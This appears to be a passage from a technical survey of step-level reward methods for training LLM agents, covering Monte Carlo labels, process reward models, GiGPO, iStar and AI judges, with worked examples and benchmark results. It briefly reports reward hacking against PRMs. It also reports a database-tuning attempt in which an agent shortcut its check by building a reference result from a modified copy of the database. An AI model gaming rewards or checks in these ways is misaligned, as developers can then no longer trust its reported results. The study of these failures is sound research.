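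These labels depend on the agent that produces the continuations. If a stronger agent started at 0.95, the six differences would add up to only 0.05 for the same steps. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most label errors to the limits of the continuing model, which can fail even after a correct step.

The difference $\Delta_t$ also includes luck in what the tool returns. The advantage of an action averages over the possible results:

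$$A(s_{t-1}, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_t)\right] - V(s_{t-1})$$

In the earlier example of searching the most likely folder, the advantage is 0.06, but the difference is +0.20 if the search finds the file and −0.15 if it doesn't. Repeating the search in a restored project won't average these two outcomes, because the file is always in the same place.

### Noise and cost

An estimate from $K$ continuations has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, where $p$ is the true success probability. At $p = 0.40$ with 8 continuations, the standard error is about 0.17, which is larger than every difference in the table except the 0.40 for the edit to B. With 8 continuations from each state, reading A would get a negative label about 18% of the time and a label of exactly zero another 17%, although it raises the success probability by 0.15.

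To separate two success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ by two standard errors, the number of continuations from each state must be

$$K = \frac{4\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

For reading A, which raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.40, this gives 76 continuations. The initial search needs 556, and the final edit needs 6. Monte Carlo labels can therefore find decisive steps with few continuations, but they need far more for the many steps that help a little.

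*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes soft labels, which record the share of continuations that succeed, from hard labels, which are 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. Hard labels look less noisy but discard most of the information. With eight continuations, the number Math-Shepherd used for its hard labels, a state with a success probability of 0.25 gets a 1 in 90% of cases and a state at 0.40 gets a 1 in 98%, so the label rarely distinguishes them. Hard labels mainly identify states from which the agent is very unlikely to recover.

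Longer tasks make the noise worse. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) analyses a chain of choices in which any wrong choice ruins the attempt. If the agent makes the right choice with probability $p$ and then succeeds with probability $P$, the effect of the right choice equals one standard error after

$$n = \frac{1-P}{(1-p)^2\,P}$$

continuations, even if the developer already knows the exact success probability before the choice. For an agent that is right 90% of the time at each choice, $n$ is about 70 with five choices still to come and about 720 with twenty. Real agents can recover from many mistakes, so this model is harsher than most tasks, but the cost rises for the same reason whenever success after a good step is rare.

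Each continuation also has to start from the state the agent had reached in the recorded run. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) applies the method to agents that repair computer networks. For every continuation, the system rebuilds an emulated network, introduces the same faults, and replays the recorded actions before the agent takes over. The researchers tested four continuations from each state, 544 in total. Doing this for every action in 30 runs of a model with 14 billion parameters would take 114,520 continuations and an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours. With only four continuations per state, each estimate of a state's value would still have a standard error of up to 0.25.

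Software sandboxes make it easier to restore an earlier state, because a developer can save a snapshot and start several copies from it. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) calls a sandbox "forkable" over $h$ steps if any fixed sequence of $h$ actions produces the same distribution of results in the restored copy as in the original. It assumes that tools behave deterministically on its training tasks, which it selects with a consistency filter. Snapshots make it unnecessary to replay earlier actions, but the agent still has to generate every continuation.

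### What a restored state can establish

The extra runs measure a step's effect only if the developer restores everything that matters to the rest of the attempt. Zhang gives this condition as a formal result. Take the same state before a step, carry out the recorded action $a$ in one copy, and carry out a reference action $a'$ in another. Both copies then continue with the same policy, step limit, final check and treatment of randomness. The average difference in outcome is an unbiased estimate of

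$$\Delta(a; q) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a) - R(a')\right], \qquad a' \sim q$$

where $R(a)$ is the outcome reward after action $a$ and $q$ is the distribution of reference actions. If $q$ is the policy itself, the result is the action's advantage. Unbiased doesn't mean precise, though, and eight pairs of runs are still very noisy.

The state includes more than the visible text. For the bug repair, it also includes the files, any running processes, and the number of turns left. Zhang distinguishes feeding the text back to the model, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the environment. Doing one does not guarantee the others. VinePPO, a method for mathematics that uses continuations as its baseline, can work from the text alone, but small differences in how the model processes the same text can still add noise. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure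 how much their results vary.

The second result formalizes the earlier example with tools X and Y. A hidden fair coin $Z$ is 0 or 1, and the text before the action is always the same. The recorded action always matches the coin, and every recorded attempt succeeds. The table gives two possible worlds that fit these records, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Coin | Recorded action | World 1: action 1 | World 1: action 0 | World 2: action 1 | World 2: action 0 |
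|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Choosing action 1 instead of action 0 raises the success rate by 0.5 in world 1 and lowers it by 0.5 in world 2. The logs are identical in both worlds, so we can't tell from them even whether action 1 helps or hurts. We could tell by restoring a state where the coin is 1 and trying action 0, which fails in world 1 and succeeds in world 2.

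How often this problem arises depends on how complete the logs are. In the construction, the action depends on the coin but the text doesn't. That can't happen if a single policy chooses every action from exactly the text in the log, plus random sampling. It can happen if the log omits part of the agent's input, or if it mixes runs from different model versions on days when a website behaved differently. With complete logs from one policy, a developer can compare actions without restoring anything, provided that the agent reaches the same history in enough runs and then takes different actions, which is rare in long tasks.

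### Learning values from ordinary runs

An ordinary run already contains one continuation from each of its steps. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) uses this to avoid restoring states. Its method, AgentPRM, runs the policy several times on each task and groups the runs that took the same action after the same history. Each action's label is the average reward of the runs in its group, with later rewards discounted. A PRM learns to predict these labels, and the policy then trains on the PRM's scores while staying close to its previous version. The new policy produces new runs, and the cycle repeats.

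Choudhury tested AgentPRM on the household tasks in ALFWorld, with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters and 10,000 runs per cycle. The success rate started at 64.9% and rose to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1% over three cycles. It reached 91.0% when the agent sampled 16 candidate actions at each turn and took the highest-scoring one. Choudhury compared AgentPRM only with prompted models and imitation of demonstrations, so the results don't show how much of the gain would remain if the same policy were trained on outcome rewards alone.

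Most groups contain few runs. When Choudhury also tried training the PRM on pairs of actions from the same state, far fewer states were usable because most appeared only once. For an action with one run, the label is the outcome of that run, so any averaging has to come from the PRM generalising across similar steps. With 10,000 runs, the labels were noisy enough to make training unstable. In one experiment, the success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then mixed in the advantages of a reference policy, estimated from many more runs, and the success rate rose steadily to 82.0%.

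Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, gave a different method the same name. Their PRM learns each step's *promise*, which is the success probability after it, and its *progress*, which is the change from the step before. In the bug repair, reading A has a promise of 0.40 and progress of 0.15. If a PRM predicts 0.30 after the search and 0.35 after the reading, each promise is off by only 0.05, but the predicted progress is 0.05, a third of the true value. Xi and colleagues therefore penalise errors in both quantities:

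$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_t - \hat Q_t)^2 + \left[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\right]^2$$

Here $M_t$ is the PRM's score for step $t$, and $\hat Q_t$ is the step's label. Using the change in promise as the advantage assumes that tools respond deterministically.

The labels come from a technique called *temporal difference learning*, which uses the PRM's own scores for later steps instead of extra continuations. Without discounting, the label for a step that comes $n$ steps before the end amounts to

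$$\hat Q_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\lambda^k M_{t+k} + \lambda^n R$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward and $\lambda$ is 0.95. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where attempts last at most six rounds, the outcome of a single run makes up at least 77% of every label. In a task with 20 rounds, its share of the first label falls to 38%. The later scores reduce the noise, but they also pass the PRM's errors back to earlier steps.

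Xi and colleagues compared these temporal difference labels with Monte Carlo labels, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their method ran 16 full attempts per task, while the Monte Carlo method ran one attempt and continued it 16 times from each step. The Monte Carlo method used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world. They then used the PRM trained on each set of labels to guide a search that kept eight partial attempts and tried eight next actions for each. The WebShop success rate was 76.0% with the temporal difference labels and 70.5% with the Monte Carlo labels. On BabyAI, the average scores were 89.8 and 88.3, respectively.

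The token saving is real, but the setup of the comparison put Monte Carlo estimation at a disadvantage. It used hard labels, which mark a state 1 if any continuation succeeds, so with 16 continuations even a state with a success probability of 0.20 gets a 1 97% of the time. It also labelled steps from one attempt per task instead of 16, so its PRM was trained on less varied steps. Soft labels from more attempts might have closed much of the gap.

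### Comparing actions from the same state

Another way to use ordinary runs is to compare the actions directly, without training a PRM. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced GiGPO, which searches a group of attempts for identical environment states, such as the same web page. It collects every action that the agent took from that state and compares the rewards that followed:

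$$A^S(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{F}, \qquad R_t = \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t} r_k$$

The mean covers all visits to the state, $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and $F$ is either the standard deviation or 1. GiGPO adds this step advantage to the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a page of search results in WebShop. In one attempt, the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it, which succeeds. In another, it clicks through to the next page and fails. If the discount is 0.9 and the agent buys the right item one step after opening it, the returns are 0.9 for opening the first item, 0.729 for opening the second and 0 for going to the next page. If $F$ is 1, the advantages are +0.36, +0.19 and −0.54. The ranking is sensible, but opening the wrong item still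 gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered, and going to the next page gets a large penalty based on one failure.

The method works well where states recur. On ALFWorld, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 86.7% with GiGPO and 72.8% with GRPO, averaged over three training runs; on WebShop, it reached 65.0% and 56.8%. More than 65% of the ALFWorld states occurred more than once, though some of that repetition came from the agent's loops and invalid actions, which became less common as it improved. The extra calculations took 0.54 seconds in an iteration of about six minutes.

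If no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. In the earlier comparison by Cui and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, GiGPO barely beat GRPO. A developer can loosen the definition of a state to find more matches, but the matched attempts may then differ in ways that affect success. In the bug repair, the files are the same at the start, after the agent searches and after it reads A, but the probability of success rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Matching on the files alone would treat these three points as one state and credit actions for what the agent had already learned.

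### Reading rewards from two models' probabilities

Language models assign a probability to every action they could write, and some methods obtain step rewards by comparing the probabilities from two models. They need neither repeated states nor extra continuations. (Some hindsight methods use a similar ratio, but show one of the models how the attempt ended.)

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second language model alongside the policy. In their method, iStar, the reward for action $a_t$ after history $h_t$ is

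$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{PRM}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{PRM}}$ is the second model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the latest saved version of the policy, and $\beta$ sets the scale. If the second model gives the reading of B a probability of 0.30 and the policy gives it 0.20, the reward is positive, at about $0.41\beta$. The second model learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other, by minimising

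$$-\log \sigma\left(\sum_t r_t^{+} - \sum_t r_t^{-}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $+$ and $-$ mark the better and worse attempts. Training therefore raises the total reward of good attempts above that of bad ones.

Liu and colleagues prove that this objective corresponds to learning a reward function over steps from preferences between whole attempts. But these preferences constrain only the attempts' total rewards. If successful attempts always contain both a useful search and a pointless one, the data don't determine how to split the reward between them, so the split depends on how the model generalises. So unlike Monte Carlo labels, these rewards don't estimate the change in success probability.

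They still seem useful for training. On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 86.5% with iStar, 84.1% with GiGPO, and 77.4% with RLOO, which is the same algorithm as iStar but uses only outcome rewards. iStar and GiGPO had three training runs each, with spreads of 2.8 and 3.9 points, so the gain over outcome rewards is much clearer than the gain over GiGPO. In a single-run comparison, rewarding whole steps gave 89.1%, against 82.0% for rewarding individual tokens.

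iStar also works in open conversations, where states almost never repeat. In SOTOPIA, a simulation of social situations, it raised a Llama model's score on hard scenarios from 7.92 to 8.06 out of 10 when the model talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these as improvements of 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, avoid training a second model at all. Reinforcement learning often penalises a policy for moving away from the reference model it started from. For an objective that subtracts $\beta$ times this divergence from the expected reward, the best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference probability of each action by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the action's advantage under that objective. Taking logarithms gives

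$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Anyone with both models can therefore score an action by how much training raised its probability, a score that Oh and colleagues call the *progress advantage*. The formula holds even when tools respond unpredictably, because the advantage averages over the possible responses. However, it assumes that training reached the best policy, which outsiders can't verify for a public model. It also recovers the advantage for the rewards used in the original training, which may differ from success on the task at hand.

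The choice of reference also matters. Companies rarely release every intermediate model, so Oh and colleagues mostly used public base models as substitutes. To test the effect, they trained a small Qwen model on Sokoban and used the progress advantage to pick one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. They picked a successful attempt every time with the true reference, but beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points with the base model.

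On four agent benchmarks, Oh and colleagues used the score to choose among eight attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, which gave an average success rate of 62.1%, compared with 54.7% for a random choice. The benefit came mainly from WebShop and airline customer service. On the other two benchmarks, the chosen attempts did no better than a single attempt in which the model always wrote its most likely next token. They also varied the method for combining token scores by task, which biases the results in the score's favour, although a fixed method still beat the baselines.

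These tests score whole attempts, so they are weaker evidence about the labels on individual steps. Another test, finding the decisive error in a failed run, was hard for every method. Oh and colleagues also measured how well the score predicts success, using the probability that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one. Across four models, this probability ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 on airline tasks and from 0.66 to 0.72 on retail tasks. On the retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge did considerably better for three of the four models, reaching 0.85 to 0.90.

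## Labelling steps with an AI judge

An *AI judge* is a language model that scores steps or whole attempts by following written instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in Oh and colleagues' retail comparison. A judge doesn't need a test suite, a restored environment or a known answer, so it can label a step as soon as the tool responds, before the outcome of the attempt is known.

### What the judge reads and answers

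To label a step, a program builds a prompt from the task, descriptions of the agent's tools, the earlier steps with their results, the step itself, and what the tool returned. It leaves out everything that happened later. When the judge chooses between actions the agent hasn't taken yet, the prompt also has no results for those actions.

Showing the judge a step's result can change the label. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a search agent looks up the classification of two plants. The judge called the query relevant but gave the step 2 points out of 6, partly because the results were about other plants. Without those results, the judge would have had less reason to mark the step down.

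Most simply, the judge can score each step on a fixed scale. It can also give the step a ternary label (good, neutral or bad), or choose the better of two actions, although both may be bad. A rubric splits the judgement into several criteria, each with its own score. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) scores the actions of coding agents this way, giving a quarter of the weight to the information an action yields, a quarter to its strategic value, and a quarter to the avoidance of errors and repetition. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a model writes a new rubric for each software issue, which may list the files that should matter, the kind of change to expect and a limit on the number of steps. Like a bad test, such a rubric can penalise a sound repair, for example one made in an unlisted file.

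For step 3 of the bug repair, the prompt might read as follows in outline:

1. You are checking one step by a coding agent. You do not know whether its attempt succeeded.
2. Task: fix the reported bug without breaking anything that works now.
3. Tools: search the project, read a file, edit a file, submit.
4. Earlier steps: a search that listed files A and B, and the full text of A.
5. Step to judge: an edit to A that changes the arguments of a function.
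6. Result: the tool confirmed the edit.
7. Question: (one of the questions in the table below).
8. Answer: quote the text that supports each claim, write "cannot tell" where nothing does, then give a label of +1, 0 or −1.

The edit fixes two target tests and breaks five others, but the judge doesn't see this because the agent never runs the tests. The judge also hasn't seen the text of B, which the agent doesn't read until step 4. The table shows how a competent judge might answer four versions of the question.

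| Question | Reasoning | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Does the edit correct a fault described in the bug report? | It corrects the faulty code in A. | +1 |
| Does the project work better after the edit than before? | Part of the bug is gone, but code that calls the function may now fail. | 0 |
| Does the edit make it more likely that the agent will complete the task? | The agent can still update the code that calls the function. | +1 |
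| Was it right to make the edit before checking what else calls the function? | The search had listed B, and the agent had not read it. | −1 |

All four answers are defensible, so the developer's choice of question determines whether training encourages or discourages the edit. A pointless folder listing would also get the 0 that the edit gets in the second row. To record both the help and the harm from the edit, a developer needs a separate label for each.

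With a rubric, the same choice is made through the criteria. Suppose the judge scores the edit out of 4 on each criterion, giving it 4 for addressing the bug, 3 for fitting a sensible plan, 1 for care with other code and 0 for new information. The total is 8 out of 16, or 0.50. If the judge marks the information criterion as not applicable to edits, the total becomes 8 out of 12, or 0.67, even though the edit earned the same points.

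### Turning the answer into a number

The judge usually prints its score in a fixed format so that a program can extract it. In Xu and colleagues' work, the judge writes a short analysis, then two numbers such as "4,6", which a program converts to 4/6, or 0.67. This fails when the judge doesn't follow the format. In their training runs, two general-purpose Qwen models gave a valid score only about 70% to 90% of the time.

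A printed score also discards information. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a judge scores two edits from 1 to 5. For the first, it gives a probability of 0.1 to a score of 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5. For the second, it gives 0.3 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 5. If the judge prints the most likely score, both edits get a 4. The average weighted by probability is 4.2 for the first and 3.8 for the second, so it ranks the first edit slightly higher.

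With only two possible answers, the calculation is a ratio. If the judge must answer YES or NO, the score is

$$\hat r = \frac{p_{\text{YES}}}{p_{\text{YES}} + p_{\text{NO}}}$$

*SWE-World* (2026) describes this as a common way to score finished software repairs, but calls it hard to interpret and sensitive to long, noisy attempts.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, extend the calculation to a finer scale, several criteria and repeated evaluations. Their prompt shows two attempts at a task and requests a score for each on a 20-level scale from incorrect to correct. Letters stand for the levels, so that each level is a single token. For criterion $c$ and repetition $k$, an attempt's score is the weighted average

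$$s_{c,k} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \phi_g\, p_{c,k}(g)$$

where $G$ is the number of levels, $p_{c,k}(g)$ is the probability that the judge gives to the letter for level $g$, and $\phi_g$ is the number that the letter stands for. The attempt's final score is the mean of $s_{c,k}$ over all criteria and repetitions. A developer can apply the same formula to a single step by showing two candidate actions instead of two attempts.

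Kwok and colleagues give an example that compares two attempts to speed up a slow database query. The successful attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared the results. The failed one gave up waiting and produced its reference result from a modified copy of the database. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually noticed this flaw but called it minor. The researchers repeated the comparison 100 times with each scoring method.

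| Scoring method | Successful attempt ahead | Tie | Failed attempt ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted average, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking each tie at random would have ranked the successful attempt higher about 56 times, so the probabilities do contain information here. But they also produce 23 to 31 wrong rankings where the printed scores produce none. In training, a wrong ranking rewards the worse of two steps, while a tie favors neither.

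The benefit is less clear across Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, because Kwok and colleagues count a comparison as correct only if the successful attempt scores higher, so a tie counts as a mistake. In one test they used GPT-5.5, which does not provide its token probabilities. Its printed scores put the successful attempt ahead in 74.9% of comparisons and tied in another 10.9%. They then gave GPT-5.5's reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Gemini's probabilities, which raised the figure to 80.1% with no ties. Breaking GPT-5.5's ties at random would also have given just over 80%, so the finer scores in that test seem to do no better than chance on the pairs that the printed scores couldn't separate.

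Repeating evaluations and using separate criteria both improve accuracy modestly. With Gemini's weighted averages, going from one evaluation to 16 raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Another test used three criteria: the task's requirements, the output format and signs of errors. Accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.4% with each criterion alone and 78.3% with all three together.

### Training a dedicated judge

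A general-purpose model can act as a judge without further training, but large models are expensive to run on every step and small ones often judge poorly. Developers can train a small judge to imitate labels or a stronger model's reasoning, or they can reward it for agreeing with labels.

A judge can learn to imitate recorded labels without writing out its reasoning. Training adjusts it until its score for each step is close to the label, which can come from people, tests, continued runs or hand-written rules. *SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan, 2026) used rules to label the steps of a coding agent that attempted 1,794 SWE-bench tasks. The rules gave credit for running commands successfully, opening relevant files, changing target files, getting good test results and avoiding repetition. Each step's label also included a discounted share of later rewards. This produced over 15,000 examples for training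 a model that outputs one number between 0 and 1.

In the evaluation, an agent based on GPT-5-mini proposed several actions at each step and took the highest-scoring one. It attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with at most 30 steps per task.

| Agent | Tasks resolved | Average steps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trained judge | 57% | 15.2 | $0.029 |
| With the trained judge | 51% | 12.2 | $0.053 |

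The agent took fewer steps but resolved six fewer tasks. With only 100 tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a benefit. The rules are probably the problem. Dihan reports an average reward of 0.489 for resolved tasks and 0.482 for unresolved ones, so even a judge that reproduced the rules perfectly would barely help predict success. An agent can open the right file, edit it and avoid repetition, but still make the wrong edit.

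The judge learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning by writing an analysis as well as a score. Xu and colleagues built their judge this way for search agents. Its prompt calls for a strict evaluation of one turn and lists three main principles: whether the agent extracted the right information from the search results, wrote a suitable query, and made the right decision about whether to search. The judge selects the principles that apply and scores the turn as the points earned divided by the points available. A step with text outside the required format gets 0.

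GPT-4o and the largest Qwen3 model scored the steps of about 2,000 attempts under these principles. The researchers discarded cases where the two scores differed by more than 0.4 and reviewed the rest by hand. When they used the same procedure for their benchmark, the discarded cases made up about 15% of the data. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the remaining labels. These labels therefore come mainly from other AI judges, and any error that both models make and the reviewers miss passes into the trained judge.

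Xu and colleagues used this judge to train Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. The table shows the percentage of exact answers, averaged over seven benchmarks. Search-R1 rewards only the final answer. The methods with judges combine this reward with the step scores, using a normalisation rule.

| Source of rewards | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (Search-R1) | 32.7 | 37.6 |
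| Untrained Qwen3-8B as judge | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| Largest Qwen3 model as judge | 33.9 | 34.0 |
| Trained judge | 37.5 | 40.0 |

At the larger size, the agent did worse with the untrained judges than with no judge, although those judges used the same principles. The trained judge was only slightly more accurate than untrained Qwen3-8B (61.3% against 59.0%) on a benchmark labelled by the same procedure, so much of its advantage may come from formatting its scores reliably.

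Removing the principles from the full method lowered a 3-billion-parameter agent's average on three of the benchmarks from 49.1% to 35.5%. Search-R1 averaged 42.9% on the same three. The drop is the clearest measurement of how much the question given to the judge affects training, though no variation across training runs is reported.

The remaining approach is to train the judge with reinforcement learning. The judge writes several analyses of the same step, each ending in a verdict, and earns a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the step's label and 0 when it doesn't. If six of eight verdicts match, GRPO's formula gives those six analyses an advantage of about +0.58 and the other two about −1.73. The labels can come from people, tests or continued runs. Nobody has to supply example analyses, because the judge generates its own. But with only two possible verdicts, a careless analysis will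 often reach the right one by luck, and training then reinforces it.

All these methods need labels from somewhere. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, try to do without them by using a language model's own probabilities. They insert a plus sign after each step of a mathematics solution to mark it correct, and a minus sign after the first wrong one. The score for a first error at step $j$ is

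$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

where $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ are the model's probabilities for the two signs after step $t$. If there is no error, the score is the sum of the plus terms for all steps. Suppose a solution has three steps with plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. A first error at step 3 scores $\log 0.9 + \log 0.8 + \log 0.7$, or −0.69. The score is −1.53 for no error, −1.71 for an error at step 2 and −2.30 for an error at step 1, so the model favours an error at step 3.

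Gadetsky and colleagues score several solutions together so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. The joint score could become very high whenever all the solutions had the same error position, so they corrected for this. They then trained a PRM by reinforcement learning to choose error positions with high joint scores. The training used the solutions that Lightman and colleagues had collected, but not their labels.

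The resulting PRM found the first error up to 15 percentage points more often than the same base model scoring each solution alone. When used as the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, it gave 4% higher accuracy than a reward for correct final answers. It was also less vulnerable to reward hacking than a PRM trained on the labels, although some reward hacking still occurred.

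All of this evidence comes from mathematics, and it is uncertain how well the method would work for agents. Agents often recover from errors, so knowing where the first error occurred is little help in judging later steps. A software edit may also depend on the contents of an unopened file, which can't be recovered from the model's probabilities.

### Having a model write the rules once

An AI judge can also write rules for labelling steps before training starts. In *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each benchmark, with one call to the model per benchmark and none during training. Ordinary code applies the rules to every step, and another program fills in the details of each task, such as the object to find and where to put it.

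Five of the rules cover *evidence*, such as whether the step revealed the location of an object the task needs. Five cover *execution*, such as whether the agent picked the object up. The other five cover *invalidity*, such as a malformed command or a repeated action with no effect. The code compares the situation before and after the step, using only what the agent could observe. If the observation doesn't show whether a rule's condition is met, the rule doesn't apply.

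The reward for step $t$ combines two parts:

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\,r_t^{F} + \lambda\,r_t^{B}$$

The first part, $r_t^{F}$, adds points for every evidence or execution rule that the step satisfies and subtracts points for every invalidity rule it triggers. The second, $r_t^{B}$, adds points only when the attempt satisfies an evidence or execution rule for the first time. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the value in the main experiments, satisfying the same evidence or execution rule again earns a fifth as much as the first time. Repeating a useful action therefore still earns the agent a little, unless the repetition triggers an invalidity rule.

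Zhang and colleagues designed these rewards for early training, when almost all attempts fail. In their sample, 96.5% of attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed, and 85.6% of the groups contained no successful attempt. People and an AI judge found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts, but the standard was lenient, because any command that ran correctly could count.

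The table shows success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 71.4 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GraphGPO | 91.7 | 75.5 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| TRCA | 92.0 | 78.4 | 94.5 | 83.8 |

TRCA clearly improves on outcome rewards alone, by 7 to 14 points. Its lead over GraphGPO, which assigns credit by linking states across attempts, is about 3 points on WebShop and too small to be reliable on ALFWorld. The comparison with GiGPO on WebShop is doubtful because the baselines may come from different set-ups. For the smaller model, the table's GiGPO score matches the one Feng and colleagues report, but its GRPO score is far higher than theirs.

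The rules work because these environments describe their state in a regular way. A similar rule for the bug repair might give credit when the agent changes a file that the search had listed. Step 3 would get a positive label under this rule, with no deduction for the damage to B. An AI judge reading the edit might suspect that other code depended on the function. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their rules with a judge that reads each step, so we don't know how much accuracy the fixed rules lose.

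### Steps that tests leave unlabelled

The main attraction of judges is that they can score the many turns that leave the code unchanged, such as a search, the reading of a file, a plan or a message to a customer. Tests give no new information about these turns. The best evidence that judges help with searching and reading comes from Xu and colleagues' experiments, which found a gain of 2.4 to 4.8 points over final-answer rewards.

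*Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) used an AI judge to assess planning, by deciding whether an agent had made all the tool calls that a question required. On 925 runs, the judge's verdicts matched human labels 74.6% of the time, while verdicts on the final answer matched 65.3% of the time. If the accompanying F1 score has its usual meaning, the judge and the human labellers both rated the run good in about 70% of cases and both rated it bad in only about 5%. A judge that approved every run would therefore have matched at least 70% of the labels, so the 74.6% figure is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it seems.

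The training results are more convincing. Li and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on a judge's verdicts about its tool calls and another on a judge's verdicts about its answers. On 855 questions with known answers, the first led to a correct answer 51.6% of the time and the second 45.2%. The reward isn't the only difference between them, because the first model learned only to plan and a separate untrained model wrote its answers. The verdicts also cover whole runs, so they don't show which tool call was missing or wasted.

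Kwok and colleagues used their method to choose an agent's next action on TauBench, which simulates customer service conversations. The agent succeeded in 48.7% of tasks when it proposed one action per step and 55.7% when the judge chose among nine. On Terminal-Bench, the same change raised success from 49.8% to 54.3%. These results show that the judge can tell better actions from worse ones during an attempt, but not how well its scores would train an agent. Kwok and colleagues leave training on multi-turn tasks to future work.

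### Cost and persistent errors

Judging every step is expensive. In the SWE-Shepherd experiment, proposing extra actions and judging them raised the cost per step to about 2.3 times its original level. The judge rereads the history at every step, so the total it reads grows faster than the length of the attempt. For a software attempt with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the averages in the set-up mentioned earlier, a judge that scores every turn reads about 4.3 million tokens if the text grows evenly. With three criteria and eight repetitions, the settings Kwok and colleagues use to compare whole attempts, it reads about 100 million. Storing the processed history between calls cuts the cost considerably, but the judge still has to run 24 times per step.

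When a prompt shows two candidates, a model may favour the first or the second because of its position. Kwok and colleagues show each candidate once in each position in the first round of comparisons, so that this preference cancels out on average, but they don't report how large it is.

A step's position in an attempt also matters. Kwok and colleagues scored attempts on Terminal-Bench after each step and measured how closely the order of the scores followed the order of the steps, with 1 meaning that the score always rose. The average was 0.85 for successful attempts and 0.77 for failed ones. Some of the rise in failed attempts may reflect real progress before the failure, and the measure ignores the size of each rise. But if the step reward is the change in score, most steps in a failed attempt could still earn a positive reward simply because they come later.

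Repeating an evaluation doesn't remove errors that the judge makes every time. After 16 evaluations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 22.5% of the comparisons between successful and failed attempts were still wrong. For the variant that used GPT-5.5's reasoning, the error rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.8% as the number of evaluations rose to 16.

Some of these errors concern facts that the judge cannot check. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an agent had to say whether King Diamond or Bob Marley was a musician from Europe. It wrote from memory that King Diamond was born in Germany, then searched for the single word "query" and got pages about a Quaker practice. The judge gave the step 1 point out of 6 because the search was useless, but it also wrote that the agent had correctly identified both musicians' origins, which nothing in the search results supported. If the query had been sensible, the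 judge might have given the step a high score despite the unsupported claim.

Asking the judge to quote evidence, as the prompt for step 3 does, makes such claims easier to spot but can't supply the missing evidence. Whether the edit to A breaks B depends on the text of B, which isn't in the record yet, so the judge's best answer is "cannot tell". The agent reads B one step later, and the record then contains the answer.

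## Labelling steps in hindsight

*Hindsight labelling* scores a step using information that becomes available after it. A labeller who waits until the attempt is over can use the whole record. For the bug repair, that includes the text of B and the final test results.

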